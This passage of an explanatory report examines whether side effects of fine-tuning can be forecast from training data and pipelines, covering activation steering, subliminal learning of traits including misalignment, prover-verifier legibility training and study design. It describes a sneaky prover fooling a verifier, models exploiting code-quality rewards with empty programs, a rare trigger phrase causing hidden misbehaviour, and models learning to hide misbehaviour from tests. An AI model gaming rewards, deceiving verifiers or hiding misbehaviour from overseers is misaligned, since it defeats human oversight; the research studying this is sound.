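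These figures don't estimate how well people would do on ordinary training data, because the team picked datasets whose effects are hard to predict. But the test was easier than real review in one respect, because it supplied a list of eight behaviours. When a language model had to propose four side effects of its own for each dataset, none of the four matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets.

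Some datasets also no longer produced their side effect when the team fine-tuned the model on them again. Each dataset was included because of a measured rise in some behaviour, often a modest one, so a few of those rises were probably due to chance. The noise ceiling therefore applies to side effects as it does to benchmark scores, and the remedy is again to train on each dataset several times.

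### Looking inside the untrained model

Wang and colleagues try to predict side effects with the model itself instead of a reader. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or word fragment. The method runs each of the $n$ training examples through the model before any training, takes the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ at the last fragment in layer $l$, and averages them:

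$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

It then asks the untrained model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and adds the average to the hidden states $a^{(l)}$ while the model answers:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the model now answers "panda" more often, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect.

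Four of the test datasets favoured a particular animal, city, politician or country without mentioning it. A keyword search and GPT-4o both found nothing in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
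| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses nearly all of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction.

The way Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ raises a further doubt. They tried values from 0 to 8 and took the best result as the prediction. In their published results for safety questions, the chosen value is the one with the largest effect, even where a smaller one came closer to the truth. Because setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, picking the largest effect could never predict a fall like the one for New York City. Anyone using the method in practice would have to fix $\alpha$ in advance.

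The method takes about 450 seconds of computing for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training. It needs access to the model's internal numbers, so an outside reviewer can't use it on a model that a company offers only as a service. It also doesn't identify which training examples are responsible for the forecast behaviour, a question that Wang and colleagues leave to later work.

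### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the strongest argument that reading the training data can't be enough to forecast a model's behaviour. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, writes training data that doesn't refer to the trait, for example lists of numbers. A student model trained on this data acquires the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this for preferences and for misalignment, and with code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

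They also proved a theorem about it. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher gets its trait from a small change $\Delta_T$ to them. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's outputs on some training input respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the original ones by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small gradient step, of size $\epsilon$, to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

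$$\Delta_S \approx \epsilon\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \epsilon\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. It moves partly in the same direction unless the teacher's outputs on that input are unchanged. The formula has no term for what the input is about.

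A model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this happens. Its answer to a question about pandas is $w_1$, and its answer to a question about numbers is $w_1 + w_2$. The teacher learns to like pandas, which raises its $w_1$ to 0.1 and so raises its answer about numbers to 0.1 as well. The student trains only on the teacher's answer about numbers. Gradient descent splits the correction equally between the two weights, raising each to 0.05, so the student's answer about pandas also rises to 0.05. If the student's weights had different roles, so that its answer about pandas was $w_1 - w_2$, the same training would leave that answer at 0, which is why the theorem requires a shared starting point.

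Even meaningless input can carry a trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a single training step on one example and finds that random noise is an effective input because it activates every part of the network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the data needn't reflect the trait's meaning. Numbers from a teacher that likes tigers may look nothing like those from a teacher that likes lions. If that is right, a reviewer couldn't learn to recognise a suspicious list of numbers by studying other examples.

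The theorem covers only one small step from a shared or very similar starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction over many steps, especially once the teacher has moved far from where it began. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested this with small models that recognise handwritten digits, and its evidence suggests that the student can keep moving in the teacher's direction for much longer than the theorem guarantees.

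In language models, the effect also depends on training settings that the data don't reveal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested for it in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Training all the weights produced no trait beyond the model's existing preferences. The trait did appear when low-rank training, which changes the model only through small added matrices, was combined with an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without passing on the trait. This counts against the theorem as an explanation, because the theorem describes plain gradient descent. The same numbers may be harmless under one configuration and not under another, so a reviewer who has only the data can't tell whether they are safe.

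A reviewer can still ask where the training data came from. If a model wrote the examples, she can find out which model, what instructions it had and whether it shares its starting weights with the model being trained. A larger language model wrote 2,000 of the billing chatbot's examples. The theorem doesn't apply to these two models because models of different sizes can't have the same weights, although Wang and colleagues cite work in which hidden preferences did pass between different models.

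### Effects that transfer between models

The same training data often produces the same side effect in different models, which suggests that most side effects don't depend on shared weights. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets with a single model of 1.7 billion weights, Qwen3-1.7B, and then trained five other models on each dataset, two from the Llama family and three larger ones from the Qwen family. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five. More than 90% of the datasets affected the Llama models, which come from another company and don't share Qwen's weights. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the choice of dataset accounted for more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or the type of misbehaviour.

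Many side effects are therefore at least partly properties of the data, so it is reasonable to try to forecast them from the data. The evidence is weaker for the effects that are hard to predict, which matter most to a reviewer. The effect transferred to all five models for 84% of the datasets where language models reading the data had predicted it correctly, compared with 53% of those where all three readers got it wrong. General effects of fine-tuning, such as the loss of stock disclaimers, could also explain some of the transfer.

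Training data can contain clues to a model's behaviour that most people miss in a short review. GPT-5.6 Sol named the intended behaviour 57% of the time, compared with 21% for researchers who spent two or three minutes on each dataset. The comparison may favour GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers opened more than the first ten examples in only 35% of trials. Nobody has tested whether they would do as well if they had an hour per dataset or could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasons.

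Transfer also suggests the shortcut of training a small model on the data first and seeing what it does. Of the datasets that changed Qwen3-1.7B, 82% had the same effect on Qwen3-14B, which is eight times larger. But Ye and colleagues tested only datasets that had already changed the small model, so their result doesn't show how often a larger model picks up a behaviour that the small one didn't. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this shortcut alone. Language models given the results of training weaker models on the same data still made worse forecasts than the formula, which didn't use those results.

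## Whether the cheaper measures predict foresight

Readability, comprehension, review time and seeded-defect detection are faster and cheaper to measure than whether reviewers can foresee side effects. They can substitute for testing foresight only if reviewers also make better forecasts about the pipelines that do well on them. No published study appears to have measured both foresight and any of these substitutes on the same training pipelines.

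### The closest evidence

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 682 real training runs. The models saw the first 20% of each run's loss or reward curve and predicted the rest, so they weren't forecasting from the pipeline alone. On 200 of the runs, adding a written description or the training code didn't consistently improve on forecasts made from the curve and settings, and the text was rarely specific to the run.

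A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to a test of legibility because it presented one change in two forms. The team trained a language model with 124 million weights 72 times. In half of the runs, a code change froze the model's word representations from step 150 of 500. GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the first 100 steps, before the change took effect. Freezing raised the final loss by 0.116 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a rise of 0.098 when given a description of the change, but a fall of 0.059 when given the complete training script, which contained the same information.

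The model did much better when it compared two scripts side by side, picking the better run in all 36 pairs. However, freezing always did harm in this experiment, so a reader who assumed that every edit makes things worse would also have got all 36 right. In a second experiment, where some changes helped and others hurt, the model again got 36 out of 36 from descriptions, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with scripts.

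These results suggest that the form of the materials can matter a great deal to a forecaster, at least when the forecaster is a language model and the change is large. They don't show that a readability score would capture the difference.

The cheaper measures aren't interchangeable either. De Silva and colleagues describe readability and comprehensibility as closely related but not equivalent. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) tried to predict five such measures from features of the code and the developer. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, its models scored between 0.46 and 0.70 on three yes-or-no measures, but about 0.16 to 0.20 on readability ratings. Part of that gap arises because a rating with several levels is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. Still, a study of foresight should test each measure separately.

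### A study that would answer the question

Researchers would need about 60 fine-tuning pipelines, each in two versions that do the same thing. The clear version has descriptive names, accurate comments and short functions. The obscure version has one-letter names, no comments and settings spread over several files. The researchers would confirm with exact reruns that both versions give identical weights, so one set of training runs would provide the outcomes for both.

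Twelve reviewers forecast the results of each pipeline. The researchers randomly assign four to read the clear version, four to read the obscure version, and four to read only a one-page description. Nobody sees the same pipeline twice. After two hours, each reviewer predicts the model's accuracy and gives a probability for each of ten side effects. The researchers lock these forecasts before training starts, then train each pipeline five times with different seeds. This requires 300 training runs and 720 forecasts. Thirty-six reviewers could make the forecasts in one 40-hour week.

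People other than the forecasters take the comprehension tests and search separate copies of the pipeline for seeded defects. If the forecasters also did these tasks, a pipeline that happened to get four strong reviewers would score well on both comprehension and foresight, and the two measures would correlate for reasons unrelated to the pipeline.

The study needs both a clear and an obscure version of each pipeline because a correlation across pipelines can mislead. A pipeline that makes one pass over ordinary support tickets is easy to read and easy to forecast because it does so little. Such pipelines could produce a strong correlation between readability and foresight even if tidying a complicated pipeline's code did not improve forecasts. Comparing two versions of the same pipeline avoids this problem. If the clear versions improve comprehension but not forecasts, a company that wants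 foresight should spend its money on something other than tidier code.

Language models could do the forecasting much more cheaply. Zhao and colleagues spent $111 on all the run-by-run forecasts for their 72 runs. But names and comments may affect people and models differently, so the study would still need human reviewers.

### How measurement error hides a correlation

Suppose that comprehension and foresight have a true correlation of 0.6 across pipelines. The comprehension test has a reliability of 0.7, and the measure of forecast accuracy has a reliability of only 0.5, because reviewers differ and training outcomes vary. If the errors are independent, the correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

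$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}} = 0.6 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.35$$

A standard approximation gives the number of pipelines needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result ($p < 0.05$):

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3 = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.371}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 60$$

The table shows how the number changes with the true correlation and the reliabilities.

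| True correlation | Reliability of comprehension test | Reliability of forecast accuracy | Observed correlation | Pipelines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 247 |

A team that ignored measurement error would plan for 20 pipelines. With the reliabilities in this example, it would miss the correlation about two times in three, and might wrongly conclude that comprehension is unrelated to foresight.

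Doubling the number of reviewers can raise the reliability of forecast accuracy from 0.5 to 0.67, as in the second row, but only if the noise comes from differences between reviewers. If it comes from run-to-run variation, the researchers need more training runs. Testing four measures instead of one also raises the number of pipelines needed from 60 to 84, because the significance threshold for each measure drops to 0.0125 to allow for the extra chances of a lucky result.

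Even a successful study would leave a wide range of plausible correlations. If 60 pipelines give an observed correlation of 0.35, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.56. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.35}$ to correct for measurement error gives a true correlation between about 0.19 and 0.94. That would show that comprehension is related to foresight, but not that a comprehension test can replace a forecasting test.

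### Forecast gain as a direct measure

Researchers could also skip the proxies and measure how much the pipeline's materials improve forecasts. Let $E_D$ be the average error of reviewers who read only a short description, $E_P$ the average error of those who also read the pipeline, and $E_0$ the error that run-to-run variation makes unavoidable. The forecast gain is

$$G = \frac{E_D - E_P}{E_D - E_0}$$

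The gain, $G$, is 0 if the pipeline adds nothing to the description and 1 if it reduces reviewers' error to the limit set by variation between runs. Suppose the billing chatbot's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the variation follows a bell curve, someone who knew the average result would still be off by about 0.8 points on average. If reviewers with the description are off by 4 points on average and those with the pipeline by 3, then $G = (4 - 3)/(4 - 0.8) \approx 0.31$. A negative gain would mean that the pipeline made reviewers' predictions worse. Bansal and colleagues' withheld-code comparison measured only part of this gain, because their models always had the original program.

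The gain can be zero even for a perfectly clear pipeline. If the only change is to make one pass over the data instead of three, reviewers can learn nearly everything they need from a one-sentence description, and the code can't add much. A company could also raise its gain by describing the pipeline vaguely, so someone independent should write the descriptions to a fixed format.

Both groups can look skilful just by knowing the base rates. Always answering "no" to Chen and colleagues' questions about fine-tuning and misbehaviour would be right about 78% of the time, so they also built a test with equal numbers of each outcome. On that test, their formula was right 69.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which read a sample of the data, was right 48.8% of the time. A study of forecast gain should also include a balanced test.

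Forecasters who have seen similar runs may be able to predict a new one without understanding the pipeline. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs, its error in predicting loss curves fell by 39%. They also retrained a statistical predictor on past runs and scored it on a scale where 0 is as accurate as repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.79 when it had seen other runs from the same experiment and 0.28 when it hadn't. A language model's training data may also describe similar runs, so the study should use new pipelines and include some changes that have unusual effects.

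The gain also depends on how the researchers score the forecasts. In the 72-run experiment, adding the script to the description slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions of the loss curves. But when the researchers used its forecasts to choose the best of 12 runs, the chosen run's final loss was further from that of the best run with the script (0.065 above) than without it (0.027 above). This difference may be chance, since there were only six groups of 12 runs. Still, a company that wants to choose between pipelines should measure whether the script improves its choices.

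### Optimising pipelines for a score

A measure that predicts foresight today may stop doing so once people or AI systems optimise for it. The best-known experiment on training models to be legible concerns maths, not code. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to get correct answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

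The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier that judged whether solutions were correct. They rewarded the prover in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did so. After each round, they trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution. People became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions as the rounds progressed.

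In another version, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. The prover learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and the researchers stopped each round when its accuracy fell below 20%. Training the prover only to convince the verifier didn't make human checkers significantly more accurate over the rounds, although this part of the human study had design flaws.

The method that did help people also made the model less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee avoid the tax by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a form that is easy to check. In their experiment with small models, accuracy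 was 57.0% for the solver alone, 56.9% for the rewritten solutions, and 22.3% for a single model trained for both goals. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Later work on code has run into similar problems. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for code quality, as judged by automatic detectors, leads it to exploit the reward. An empty program, for example, has no security holes. The method therefore combines two rewards:

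$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an empty program that scores 1 for quality and 0 for function gets 0.5, while a working program with a quality score of 0.6 gets 0.8. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) changed models' internal states to make their code more readable and found that correctness declined as the intervention got stronger.

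The broadest evidence is *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. When a technique optimised a single automatic signal, models often scored well on it without improving the code, for example by making repairs that passed the checker but did not satisfy human reviewers. The review found no well-documented study that rewarded a model for readability during reinforcement learning and then measured readability independently.

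Kadam also tested ten techniques on four models. When a model repeatedly revised its code to fix the problems a checker reported, the checker found fewer problems, but another language model rated the code lower for all four models. Generating several programs and keeping the one the checker ranked highest worked better. It matched or beat most of the other techniques, even on measures that the ranking didn't use. Picking the best of a few ordinary attempts optimizes for a score less strongly than training against it does. But for two of the models, correctness fell as the number of attempts grew.

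If an AI system rewrites the billing chatbot's code to be more readable, an exact rerun would catch any change to the loss function. But the rerun wouldn't stop the system from moving the filter's 20-word rule from the code into a settings file. That removes an `if` and lowers the complexity score, but gives the reviewer another file to open. The company would also need to repeat the forecasting test on pipelines written after the score became a target, because a correlation found in older pipelines might no longer hold.

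### Inspecting the process or testing the model

Inspecting the pipeline might reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss, because tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a phrase that appears in one conversation in a million. A test with 100,000 ordinary conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. Someone who inspects the training data might find the examples that taught the behaviour, or at least notice that they came from an unknown source. Some researchers doubt that foresight from the pipeline matters much, because a company can test the finished model.

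Testing and correcting a model repeatedly can also make the tests less informative. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training in response to failed tests can overfit to those tests, and may teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. Training-run assessments are meant to address the same problem, since a good forecast would let developers change the data before they create a misaligned model.

The case for relying on tests is that a reviewer may not be able to learn what she needs from the pipeline. Researchers who read fine-tuning data identified a resulting side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and some faults are in libraries or hardware that reviewers never see. Watching the training run can also miss failures. When Zhao and colleagues tried to predict which runs would fail, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs, their best practical method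 caught 41% of the failures. Runs differ, so even a perfect understanding of the pipeline wouldn't show how one particular model behaves, and the company has to test the model it plans to release.

Tests show how a model behaves in the situations they cover, while process review is most valuable for the situations they don't cover. But researchers can check a reviewer's foresight only by testing finished models. It is encouraging when reviewers correctly predict flattery or invented refund rules, but we would be extrapolating if we assumed they could also predict behaviour that a model hides from every test. Until reviewers have a better record, a reassuring process review shouldn't outweigh a failed test, though a worrying review is still a good reason to test further.

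An experiment could measure how much process review adds by counting the problems that only process review finds, which matters more than which method finds more. Researchers could train 20 small models, each with one planted problem, and give one team only the models and another only the pipelines. Suppose the first team finds 12 problems and the second finds 8. If the first team also found 6 of those 8, inspecting the pipelines added 2 problems, but if it found 2 of them, inspecting the pipelines added 6.

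### A scorecard for the billing chatbot

A company can report the measures side by side. For the billing chatbot, a scorecard might look like this:

| Measure | Result | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity of the training loop | 4 | Ignores the data and settings |
| Examples with a traceable source | 60 of 100 sampled (95% range 50% to 69%) | Reviewer tried to trace each one |
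| Questions about the documentation | 19 of 20, or 0.9 above chance | One engineer, two hours, no running |
| Comprehension questions | 0.7 above chance | Two hours, no running |
| Seeded defects found in the code | 9 of 10 | Reading only |
| Seeded defects found in the data recipe | 3 of 10 (95% range 11% to 60%) | Reading only |
| False alarms | 7 of 28 reports | Auditor checked each report by running the code |
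| Reruns | Similar, not identical | Accuracy varies by 1 point (standard deviation) |
| Forecast gain for accuracy | 0.31 | Four reviewers per group, so possibly chance |
| Forecasts of behaviour | 12 of 20, or 0.2 above chance (95% range −0.2 to 0.6) | One engineer, two hours, no running |

The "above chance" scale runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. A manager can see from the table that the code is in good shape, that reviewers miss most faults in the data recipe, and that nobody has shown much ability to predict how the chatbot will behave.

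Combining the scores into one total would hide poor forecasts. The scores for documentation (0.9), comprehension (0.7), all seeded defects (0.6) and behaviour forecasts (0.2) average 0.60. If the company rewrote its comments and raised the first two scores to 1.0 and 0.9, the average would rise to 0.68 even though the forecasts had not improved. Using the lowest score as the total, as the ML Test Score does, would avoid this problem, but here the lowest score comes from only 20 questions and could easily be due to chance. Kadam likewise does not combine correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security into one score for code.

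A total also depends on arbitrary weights. Suppose the pipeline for the company's delivery chatbot scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 on the same four measures. With equal weights, the billing pipeline has the higher total, 0.60 to 0.55. If behaviour forecasts count for half the total, the delivery pipeline has the higher total, 0.57 to 0.47. For a company that cares about foresight, the weights should depend on how well each measure predicts it, and researchers would need something like the 60-pipeline study to measure that.
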